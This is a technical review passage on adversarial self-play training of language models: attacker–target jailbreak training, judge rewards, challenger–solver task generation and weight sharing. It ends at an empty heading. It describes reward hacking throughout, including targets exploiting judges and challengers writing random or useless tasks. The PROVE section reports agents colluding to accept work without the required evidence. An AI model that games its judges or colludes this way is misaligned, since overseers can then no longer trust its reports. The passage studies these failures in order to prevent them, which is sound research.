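Some exploits are predictable enough for a simple program to catch. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses rule-based checks in AdvGRPO, a method that updates an attacker and a target in turns, with the language model GPT-4.1 as judge. On a harmful seed, the target earns 1 − A, where A is the judge's score for how well the attack worked. The target could gain by answering in a language the judge is bad at scoring, without resisting the attack. To prevent this, the program sets the target's reward to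 zero, the lowest possible value, if the seed is in English and more than 30 per cent of the letters in the response are non-Latin.

Another rule penalizes the attacker for answering the harmful request itself instead of persuading the target to answer, which it often starts to do in attacks that run over several messages. If the attacker's message contains signs of this, such as code blocks, headings or numbered lists, the program sets its prompt-quality score to zero. The attacker keeps its reward for A, which has twice the weight, so it can still gain if the target goes along with what it wrote.

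No argument in a response can change how a rule like this is applied, but the rule covers only the cases its designer foresaw. A harmful answer in Spanish, or in a cipher that uses Latin letters, would pass the language check. If a user asked in English for a Japanese translation, a correct one would earn nothing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also make the judge's score harder to raise by doing well on only one criterion. The judge rates each response from 0 to 10 for how closely it serves the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and the program computes

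A = a × (c + d) / 200.

A detailed and harmful response to some other request has a = 0 and so scores zero, whereas a plain average of the three ratings could give it 0.67. But the attacker can still get half the maximum score for a response that the judge rates as harmless, because ratings of 10 for a, 10 for d and 0 for harm give 0.5.

How much these rules help is unknown, because the ablations leave them in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each variant in the ablations three times, and the standard deviation of attack success on WildJailbreak was between 5 and 17 percentage points, which shows how much results can vary by chance. AdvGame's 22-point difference between single and paired judging is larger, but Paulus and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs.

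### Testing with judges that took no part in training

If the same judge sets the rewards and grades the final test, any judge error that the target has learned to exploit will also raise its safety score on that test. Self-RedTeam is open to this objection because it used WildGuard for both. Liu and colleagues answer the objection with three kinds of evidence.

They retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and again graded the result with WildGuard. The new model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 measures and tied on another. It should have done worse if the earlier gains had come from fitting WildGuard's quirks. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the new model 44.1 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for the WildGuard-trained model and 86.4 per cent for the original model.

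Quirks of WildGuard are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but the two classifiers may share errors. Qwen3Guard is the newer and more capable judge, so better training could have hidden a small loss from no longer fitting WildGuard. The two measures that got slightly worse both measured compliance with harmless requests, which suggests that the new model also refused a little more.

Liu and colleagues also ran three automated attack methods that adapt to the target, and graded the results with judges not used in training. A HarmBench classifier graded PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o graded X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages. Attack success fell for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 under all three methods. This is their strongest evidence, because both the attacks and the judges were new to the target. The size of the improvement is less certain. On the 7-billion-parameter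 model, X-Teaming's success fell only from 88 to 80 per cent, a difference of four of the 50 harmful requests tested.

Liu and colleagues also argue that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench come with predefined labels and so don't depend on a judge. The labels settle whether a request is harmful, which removes one source of error. But a classifier still has to decide whether the target refused or gave a harmful answer, and a target would learn to exploit that verdict. They write that Self-RedTeam improved on all four benchmarks, but for Llama 3.1 the rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1 to 95.8 per cent.

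The safety benchmarks have another flaw that changing the classifier would not fix. The test program cuts each answer to 512 tokens (word fragments) before sending it to a classifier, so a target that began with a long safety lecture and then complied could pass. Having people read a sample of full responses would catch this.

### Rewarding a judge for its evidence

A designer could also let the judge learn during training, so that its errors don't stay fixed. The judge then needs its own reward. The obvious choice is to reward correct verdicts, but this can teach the judge to stop checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game where two AI agents, neither of them an attacker, judge each other's work over ten episodes.

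In each episode, both agents solve a task with software tools, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool use. In the main version of the game, neither agent can send its complete log, because logs are typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long and each agent can send only about 1,000. The rules therefore require both agents to reject. But the game awards 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work, and the agents remember the results of earlier episodes.

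Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. Without the log, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting blindly scores higher whenever p is greater than 1/2. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 86 per cent of its tasks. At p = 0.86, accepting earns 8.6 points and rejecting earns 1.4, and an agent that follows the rule and rejects is told 86 per cent of the time that its verdict was wrong. One agent wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".

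No agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but by the sixth every untrained agent had done so at least once. Over the ten episodes, both agents accepted without evidence 65 per cent of the time, which Luo and colleagues call collusion.

The calculation also applies to a safety judge. If the target is safe 95 per cent of the time, a judge that calls every response safe will be right 95 per cent of the time. As joint training makes the target safer, this strategy becomes more accurate, so a judge rewarded for accuracy has more incentive to use it.

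An extra penalty for accepting incorrect work is a fragile solution. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting incorrect work costs a further λ. Luo and colleagues show that blind acceptance still pays if

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

To deter it, the penalty must exceed 10.3 at p = 0.86 and 196 at p = 0.99. A penalty that works early in training can therefore become too small as the agents improve.

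PROVE instead bases the reward on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 whatever the value of p. An agent that always rejects without seeing the log gives up the chance of earning 1, so it still has a reason to ask for the log when the message limit allows it. A program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into pieces of 50 characters and checking that at least 99 per cent of them appear exactly in the messages. The reward does not depend on any language model's judgement. During training the agents still see the game's misleading feedback, and only the updates use the new reward.

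After 192 training games of six episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65 to 1 per cent on new ten-episode games. The share of their own tasks that the agents solved barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent. In a version of the game where the log could be sent, they accepted 92.3 per cent of the time once it arrived, about as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained agent in the same position.

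PROVE needs evidence that a program can check and the agents can't forge. Some attacks on targets that use tools leave this kind of evidence, such as a record that the target sent a private file to the wrong address. Harmful advice usually doesn't, and Luo and colleagues accept that their method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. A designer could require the judge to quote the harmful passage and have a program confirm that it appears in the response. That would stop the judge from inventing a failure, but it would not show that the passage was harmful, or that a response the judge passed was safe.

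## Training a challenger to write tasks for a solver

In programming and mathematics, a program can check most answers, so training depends less on a fallible judge. Researchers in these fields train an adversary, called the challenger, to write problems instead of attacks. A solver attempts the problems, and the challenger earns reward when they are hard but solvable. If they didn't have to be solvable, the challenger could earn the most reward by writing impossible problems, from which the solver would learn nothing.

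The method is called asymmetric self-play. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version in which a demonstrator looks for the simplest task it can complete and a learner can't. The demonstrator's success shows that the task is possible. Most language-model versions instead judge difficulty by how often the solver succeeds, but useless problems can easily satisfy this measure. The results matter for attackers too, because an attacker also chooses what its partner trains on.

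### The challenger's best solve rate

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse this game for a method in which one language model plays both roles. As challenger, the model receives a real code repository, breaks some of the code and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it sees the missing tests as a specification and tries to repair the code. A program runs the original tests on each repair. Let s be the share of the solver's G attempts that succeed, where G is usually 8. The challenger's reward r(s) is

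- −α if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, with α set to 0.8;
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise.

A bug that fails the automatic validity checks earns −1. One of these checks requires that enough tests pass before the bug is added and fail afterwards.

This reward seems to favour solve rates as close to zero as possible. But the challenger controls only the task, which gives each attempt some probability p of success, and the observed s varies around p by chance. The expected reward is therefore a binomial average over the number of successes k:

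R(p) = Σ (from k = 0 to G) C(G, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴳ⁻ᵏ × r(k/G).

The sum simplifies. The formula 1 − (1 + α)s already gives −α at s = 1, so the only exception is s = 0, where it would give 1 and the actual reward is −α. That shortfall of 1 + α occurs with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, so

R(p) = 1 − (1 + α) × [p + (1 − p)ᴳ].

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for making the task easier, and the second is the probability that every attempt fails. Their sum is smallest at p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)), which is about 0.26 for eight attempts. Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 0.2.

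| True chance of success, p | Expected reward, R(p) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | −0.62 |

The penalty α affects the height of the peak but not its position. More attempts move the peak to a lower p, 0.17 for 16 attempts and 0.06 for 64, because a larger sample makes it easier to distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. Other rewards of this type behave in the same way. *More* (2026), for example, gives the challenger a reward of 1 − s if any attempt succeeds and zero otherwise. The expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)ᴳ, which peaks at the same p.

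The reward R(p) does not depend on the task's subject. Once the challenger can keep the solver at 26 per cent, it receives the maximum reward and has no incentive to vary its tasks.

### Tasks that reach the peak and teach nothing

Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of strategy that exploit this. One is to make success random. If the challenger writes the tests, it can write one that draws a random number and passes with probability p*, whatever the solver does. If the designer required a test to always give the same result on the same code, the challenger could compute the draw from a hash of the solver's code, a number that looks random but is fixed by the text. Each distinct repair would then pass or fail consistently, but still by luck. If the original code has to pass, the test can include an exception for its hash.

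Fixing the tests in advance doesn't prevent this either. The challenger can put the random failure into the code itself and obfuscate the whole codebase so the solver can't find what to remove. The solver's best response is to leave the code unchanged. It gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and averages about −0.5, so this is a degenerate equilibrium but not collusion.

The other strategy, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, needs less freedom. The challenger finds one kind of problem with adjustable difficulty and sets only that. In their example, long multiplication, the challenger adds digits as the solver improves. Since no solver can multiply arbitrarily long numbers, the solve rate can stay at the peak indefinitely. Chaining problems together has the same effect. If the solver gets 70 per cent of some exercise right, chaining four gives a solve rate of 24 per cent.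 If it improves to 80 per cent, chaining six gives 26 per cent. The problems are real and the solver may learn from them at first, but it learns nothing about other kinds of problem.

Random tests are so far a theoretical worry. Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent challenger might not invent them if it did not know how its own training worked. Tunnel vision does not require that knowledge, and something like it has appeared in practice. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a challenger to write practice theorems for a solver that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When the reward depended only on the solve rate, more than 80 per cent of the challenger's theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", often long and convoluted. The researchers saw this because they trained for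 longer than earlier projects had.

Penalising a challenger for concentrating on one kind of task can lead it to concentrate on another. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a probe that predicts how useful a task will be supplied the challenger's reward, and many of the resulting tasks came from one family. The researchers trained a second probe to score that family lower. When the second probe alone supplied the reward, the challenger switched to very easy text-manipulation tasks. Of its valid tasks, 99.9 per cent were on one topic, and the solver got 88.6 per cent of all the challenger's tasks right on all eight attempts. The intended design avoids this by using the lower of the two probes' scores as the reward.

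### Keeping the challenger close to real problems

Wei and colleagues conclude that designers should not want this kind of self-play to reach its logical endpoint. They recommend grounding the challenger in large and varied real data, such as code repositories, and keeping it close to the strategy in its initial instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued human examples, because the pair's language can drift from ordinary usage.

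Their own experiments support the advice on grounding. A challenger told only to introduce a bug tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and its solver improved least. Telling the challenger to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing those instructions with instructions to undo past changes recorded in the repository's history worked best. The method raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which test whether a model can fix real software problems.

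The experiments also suggest that the solve-rate reward was hardly needed. Wei and colleagues trained a version in which the challenger earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, and it did almost as well. They suspect that the challenger can learn little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy number based on eight attempts. If so, dropping the solve rate from the reward does little harm and removes the incentive for both random tests and tunnel vision. But their runs lasted only 150 training steps, so the effects of either reward over longer training are unknown.

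Bailey and colleagues kept the solve-rate reward and multiplied it by a score from a third model, the Guide. The Guide rates how simply a practice theorem is stated and how relevant it is to an unsolved target theorem. With the Guide, the share of practice theorems with "A or B" conclusions stayed close to the share among the target theorems. Curves fitted to the training results predict that the solver's eventual success rate would be 7 per cent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

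The challenger could learn to fool the Guide, which is itself a judge, although the Guide's scores stayed high without obvious exploitation over 200 rounds. The researchers also read the problems from a long trial run, identified the flaws and instructed the Guide to mark them down. This is sensible, but it means the Guide has mostly been shown to work against flaws that people had already noticed.

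### Filtering tasks before the solver trains on them

A low reward discourages the challenger from writing a bad task again, but it doesn't keep that task out of the solver's training data. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that a data filter, which they call a gate, matters more for stability than either player's reward.

In their main experiment, the challenger writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. One small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles. The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in the right format gets in.

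Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. The solver's reward is either grounded or based on self-consistency. A grounded reward depends on whether the answer matches the program's real output. For self-consistency, the solver gives 16 answers to each problem, and the reward for each answer is the share of the 16 that agree with it. The challenger's reward is higher the less often the solver succeeds. Success means matching the program's real output if the challenger is grounded, and matching the output that the challenger itself stated if it is ungrounded.

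They repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operators on whole numbers, where every valid expression has exactly one answer. This rules out explanations that depend on quirks of Python or on what the model already knew about it. The table shows final accuracy for the seven configurations. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Challenger's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
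|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate learned, even when neither reward used the real output, and every run without it ended far below the untrained model.

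The self-consistency runs failed because the solver could give consistent answers more easily than correct ones. Sixteen identical answers receive the full reward of 1 whether they are right or wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, learns by comparing the answers in each group, so once they all agree, the solver stops changing. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the self-consistency reward and the solver's real accuracy. Without the gate, the gap rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost always wrong. With the gate, the gap stayed near zero when both rewards were ungrounded, presumably because the correct answer is the easiest one to agree on when a problem has a definite answer that the model can often find.

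Grounded solvers failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the training data filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, such as the order in which Python prints a set. A single run of such a program is a poor check on the solver's answer. These programs can't be written in the small language, and grounded solvers trained on it stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing. But that test had only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is large compared with the gains from the gate.

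Surprisingly, giving the challenger access to the right answers made the collapse faster when the gate was off and the solver was self-consistent. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, "proposer" being their word for the challenger. They argue that a grounded challenger writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The right answers never reach the solver, whose reward still depends only on agreement.

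This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Pu and colleagues write that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which would suggest the opposite. The final scores in the small language also count against the explanation, at 0.38 for the grounded challenger and 0.18 for the ungrounded one. A safer conclusion is that grounding the challenger does not make up for an ungrounded solver.

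To find out how strict the gate has to be, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the tasks that failed its check, with both rewards ungrounded. At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between self-consistency and real accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but at 40 per cent it was 0.004. Even this collapse was not visible in an average over several kinds of test, which was 0.329 at 40 per cent, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average did not fall below that value until the 70 per cent setting. The training gap therefore gives a much earlier warning than validation scores, though computing it requires some source of true answers.

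A small leak may also do more harm than these figures suggest. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps, then let 5 per cent of the failing tasks through. By step 500, validation accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. The same leak from the start had barely lowered accuracy, so either late leaks are worse or results vary a lot between runs.

With a strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of the challenger's outputs entered the training pool late in training, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

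This gate also wouldn't stop a challenger from writing useless tasks, because it only excludes ill-defined ones. A program that prints the remainder when a cryptographic hash is divided by four gives the same output every time, so it would pass. A solver that can't compute the hash and guesses at random would be right a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the best solve rate for the challenger.

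For attackers and targets, a gate would remove invalid attacks from the target's training data as well as withhold the attacker's reward for them. In MAGIC, for example, it could discard the harmless questions that the attacker makes out of harmful seeds. However, no program can check whether an attack is valid as reliably as running Python code twice can check a task.

### Paying the challenger for regret

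Dennis and colleagues proposed a different payment in PAIRED, which they tested on mazes and a simulated hopping robot. PAIRED trains a challenger and two solvers. The protagonist is the solver that the designer wants to improve, and the antagonist provides a standard of comparison. Both attempt the same task, and the challenger earns

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

If a maze has no route to the goal, both solvers score zero and so does the challenger. If the maze is trivial, both solvers do well and the challenger again scores about zero. The challenger is rewarded only for tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't. Among those, it should prefer the easiest, because solvers score higher on shorter routes. A solver that reaches the goal after M of T allowed steps scores 1 − 0.9 × M/T, so with 250 steps allowed, the antagonist scores 0.91 for a 25-step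 route and 0.55 for a 125-step one. As the protagonist learns the easy mazes, the challenger has to make harder ones.

After training, Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes that people had designed. It solved a labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a harder maze in 18 per cent. A solver trained with a challenger that was rewarded simply for the solver's failures solved the labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and the harder maze in none.

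True regret also removes the reward for random tests, because both solvers pass them equally often. PAIRED's estimate of regret does not. To reduce noise, it subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score over several attempts. If both solvers pass a test with probability p, the best of G attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ, and the estimate averages

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − p.

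This is the same expression as before. With eight attempts it again peaks at 0.26, where the challenger receives a reward of 0.65 for a task on which the solvers are equally good. Using averages for both would remove this reward but make the signal noisier.

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED minimizes the protagonist's largest possible regret if the challenger and the antagonist jointly play their best response. The proof treats the challenger and the antagonist as one player, which makes the game zero-sum against the protagonist. At a Nash equilibrium without this coordination, the protagonist is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist on every task. That guarantee is weak if the antagonist is weak, and *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that training stalls if the antagonist stops improving.

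The challenger and antagonist thus share a reward by design, and they can raise it without finding useful tasks. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when Dennis's team tried a version in which the challenger applied forces to a simulated robot as it moved. The challenger seemed to tell the two solvers apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and pushing the protagonist noticeably harder. The team did not fully establish how. The solvers may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which was in control. The antagonist might then have learned to return to positions the challenger could recognise.

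The published robot experiment prevents this because the challenger sees only the time step and both solvers receive the same forces. In any similar design, the challenger should also have to commit to a task before it can learn which solver will attempt it.

Identical tasks don't rule out every bad outcome, though. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the challenger draws the track. Early on, the challenger exploited the protagonist's weaknesses so heavily that the protagonist never recovered. The challenger then drew simpler and simpler tracks, on which the antagonist kept winning, and after five million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a simple round one. Regret should push the challenger towards harder tasks as the protagonist learns, but here the protagonist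 wasn't learning, so the challenger was still rewarded for easy tracks.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. An entropy bonus rewards the models for varying their choices, and behavioural cloning trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which by construction can already do the task. The table shows the average share of twelve test mazes solved after training on mazes with at most 25 blocks.

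| Method | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
| With cloning only | 18% |
| With entropy bonus only | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Robust PLR, in the last row, comes from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) and has no trained challenger. It generates mazes at random and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The repaired version of PAIRED only roughly matched it.

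Dennis and colleagues tested versions with no fixed antagonist, in which whichever solver did best on a task became the standard for the others. This left the challenger with no permanent partner to favour, but the solvers did worse than with the original method.

Regret has a more basic drawback for safety training, where the antagonist would be a second target. An attacker would get no reward for an attack that broke both targets equally, though such an attack may be the most important one to find. Regret suits puzzles because it gives no reward for unsolvable ones, which have no value. But a target can nearly always refuse, so a model could usually learn to resist even an attack that works on every current model.

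A more direct option is to reward the challenger for how much the solver learns. SOAR, a method that *CompassPlay* (2026) describes and reimplements, trains a copy of the solver on a group of new tasks and rewards the challenger for the copy's improvement on reference problems. Random tests should receive no reward under this method, but each reward requires a separate training run. CompassPlay approximates the improvement by checking whether a task would push the solver's weights in the same direction as the reference problems would. Compared with a solve-rate reward, this approximation raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics.

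It also created a new exploit in a theorem-proving version, where the challenger could see the theorem that served as its reference. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of the challenger's eligible tasks were near-copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying, and hiding the reference from the challenger would also suppress it.

### Freezing the challenger

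A designer might instead leave the challenger untrained. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried this with Absolute Zero Reasoner, a method in which one model writes and solves coding problems. They measured the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, and a model with very low entropy explores little. In a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy stayed higher when they didn't train the challenger role. They think this is because training both roles doubles the pressure on the same weights.

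Because the roles share weights, this challenger still changed as the solver learned. CompassPlay reports a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training only the solver role gave average scores of 55.0 per cent on coding and 48.0 per cent on mathematics. Also training the challenger, with the usual solve-rate reward, raised the coding average to 56.9 per cent but left mathematics almost unchanged at 47.7 per cent. The solver-only figures come from a single run.

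A challenger with separate, frozen weights is more limiting. Bailey and colleagues found that their solver soon learned all it could from such a challenger, and that training the challenger under the Guide's supervision worked better over a long run.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) keeps the task generator frozen but selects harder tasks more often as the solver improves, multiplying each task's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its difficulty. The best policy under a KL penalty in AdvGame has the same formula, so the method directly targets the distribution that a trained challenger would approach. A frozen generator is unlikely to write a randomised test or obfuscate a codebase, and selection can't teach it to. But selection also can't supply useful problems that the generator would almost never write, which is the main reason to train a challenger.

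## Deciding whether the two models share weights

Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for its attacker and target, just as several of the methods above use one model as both challenger and solver. The model receives one set of instructions for writing attacks and another for responding. Sharing weights saves memory, but what the model learns in one role can change its behaviour in the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing turns the contest into a model agreeing with itself. Their derivation does not establish this, and the experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. There are better, practical reasons to give the attacker its own weights. Doing so makes it easier to get the attacker to be willing to attack, and the developer doesn't have to release it with the target.

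### Three ways to arrange the weights

A designer can train one model in both roles, train two separate models, or freeze one base model and train a small adapter for each role. La Malfa and colleagues propose the third option in Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. Their adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix of the base model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 weights, or 1.6 per cent of the original 16.8 million.

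The table compares rough memory requirements for a model with 14 billion weights. It assumes a common training set-up that needs 16 bytes for each weight it updates and 2 bytes for each weight it only reads. It excludes memory for the text and for the frozen reference copy that a KL penalty needs.

| Arrangement | Weights trained | Memory | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 14 billion | 224 GB | Learning one role damages the other |
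| Frozen base with two adapters | 0.25 billion | 32 GB | Unstable training, limited capacity |
| Two separate models | 28 billion | 448 GB | One model falls too far behind |

La Malfa and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter version in five hours on three H200 graphics processors. Paulus and colleagues used 16 H200s for up to 48 hours to train AdvGame's two separate models, each about half that size. AdvGame also ran for many more steps, so separate weights explain only part of the difference in compute.

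### The self-agreement argument

La Malfa and colleagues base their argument on the formula for one update. Let π be the shared policy and r(x, y) the score for prompt x and response y in Self-RedTeam's idealised game. A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the weights to raise some quantity fastest, so following ∇ log π(y | x) makes the response y more probable. Adding the attacker's gradient to the target's gives

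combined update = average of r(x, y) × [∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x)].

The first term in the brackets trains the target and the second trains the attacker. Their effect depends on the sign of r:

- If the target resisted with a useful response, r is positive. The update makes the safe response more probable and the attack less probable. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles instead of discovering stronger attacks.
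- If the attack worked, r is negative. The update makes the attack more probable and the harmful response less probable. They argue that these changes collide in the same weights and leave the model in a "stagnant middle ground".

Both cases would also occur with separate models. A separate attacker would still drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work, and a separate target would still learn to resist them. Sharing weights adds only the side effects that updating one role has on the other.

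The paper's account of those side effects has a flaw. It defines the target's objective as the average of r and the attacker's as the average of −r, both taken over prompts and responses from the same weights. One objective is therefore the negative of the other for any weights, so their gradients add up to zero instead of the formula above. The gradients also can never point the same way, although the paper discusses what happens when they do.

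The formula is correct if each role's gradient covers only the text written in that role. Call these partial gradients g_A for the attacker's prompts and g_T for the target's responses. Real training uses gradients of this kind, so the argument can be rebuilt on them. For a small step of size η that weights both roles equally, the effects are approximately:

| Effect of one update | Separate weights | Shared weights |
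|---|---|---|
| Target's gain against the current attacks | η × \|g_T\|² | η × (\|g_T\|² + g_A · g_T) |
| Attacker's gain against the current target | η × \|g_A\|² | η × (\|g_A\|² + g_A · g_T) |
| Change in the average score | η × (\|g_T\|² − \|g_A\|²) | η × (\|g_T\|² − \|g_A\|²) |

When the partial gradients point in opposing directions, the product g_A · g_T is negative and both roles learn less than they would with separate weights, whereas a positive product means both learn more. The product cancels out of the average score in either case, so training curves would not show it. A pair with a persistently negative product could look evenly matched while both roles learned less than separate models would have, which is close to the failure that La Malfa and colleagues describe.

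The roles' opposite rewards don't guarantee that the product is negative, although Wen and colleagues, who trained separate models in MAGIC, write that sharing inevitably causes gradient conflicts. The two roles also work from different instructions, which the formula leaves out. If the model could set its behaviour under each set of instructions independently, the product would be zero. Real networks carry over some of what they learn in one role to the other, which could hurt or help. Practice at refusing harmful requests could make the model reluctant to write attacks, while practice at disguising requests could help it recognise disguises. The sign of the product therefore has to be measured, which a designer can do by computing the two partial gradients separately from time to time and comparing their directions.

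### Adapters against shared weights

To test their method, La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's code to train a pair of adapters on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, with the same judge. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the original models, the Self-RedTeam versions and the adapter versions.

| Model size | Test | Original | Shared weights | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
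| 3 billion | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 billion | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7 billion | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 7 billion | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14 billion | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| 14 billion | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The paper uses seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. The adapters did better on all seven for the smallest model, on three (with one tie) for the middle one, and on two for the largest. A larger model may have more capacity to keep the roles separate. But the largest model's adapters may have needed longer training, since their WildJailbreak figure was still falling, from 82.8 per cent at step 50 to 70.6 per cent at step 125.

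La Malfa and colleagues also ran contests on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each attack obtained substantive help. They give these results for the two smaller sizes:

| Contest | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter attacker against shared-weight target | 17% | 18% |
| Shared-weight attacker against adapter target | 6% | 6% |
| Adapter attacker against original model | 35% | 24% |
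| Shared-weight attacker against original model | 18% | 9% |

They conclude from the first two rows that the shared-weight target is much more permissive, but those rows differ in both attacker and target. The last two rows keep the target fixed and show that the adapter attackers are stronger. At 7 billion parameters, the adapter attacker kept three quarters of its success rate when it moved from the original model to the shared-weight target, and the shared-weight attacker kept two thirds of its success rate against the adapter target. The two targets therefore seem about equally robust, and most of the gap comes from the attackers. At 3 billion, the fractions are about a half and a third, so the adapter target may be somewhat better there too, as the benchmarks suggest.

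The smallest shared-weight attacker sometimes lost because it didn't write an attack at all. According to a GPT-5.4 analysis reproduced in the paper, it often produced an instruction such as "make the prompt more detailed" instead. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote coherent attacks, but they averaged only 90 tokens, compared with 251 for the adapter attacker. At 14 billion parameters the lengths were much closer, averaging 122 tokens for the shared-weight attacker and 136 for the adapter attacker.

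These comparisons can't show that separation made the attackers stronger, because adapters differ from full training in other ways. An adapter limits how far a model can move from its starting point, which tends to protect its general abilities. On five reasoning tests, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 74.5 per cent before training, 67.1 after Self-RedTeam and 73.8 with its adapter. An attacker that has lost some general ability may write unusable prompts whether or not it shares weights with the target. Training one adapter in both roles would have helped distinguish these explanations, but La Malfa and colleagues trained only pairs of adapters.

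The adapter runs also produced the collapses into repeated exclamation marks mentioned earlier. A rank-32 version of the 7-billion-parameter model still worked at step 50, when 19.4 per cent of HarmBench attacks succeeded. By step 100, the attack success rate was 98.4 per cent, and compliance with harmless XSTest questions had fallen from 90.4 to 3.2 per cent. The main results for that model size come from a rank-16 version that did not collapse. When using adapters, it is therefore worth saving and testing intermediate versions, and a fair comparison should include the failed runs.

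### MAGIC's separate models

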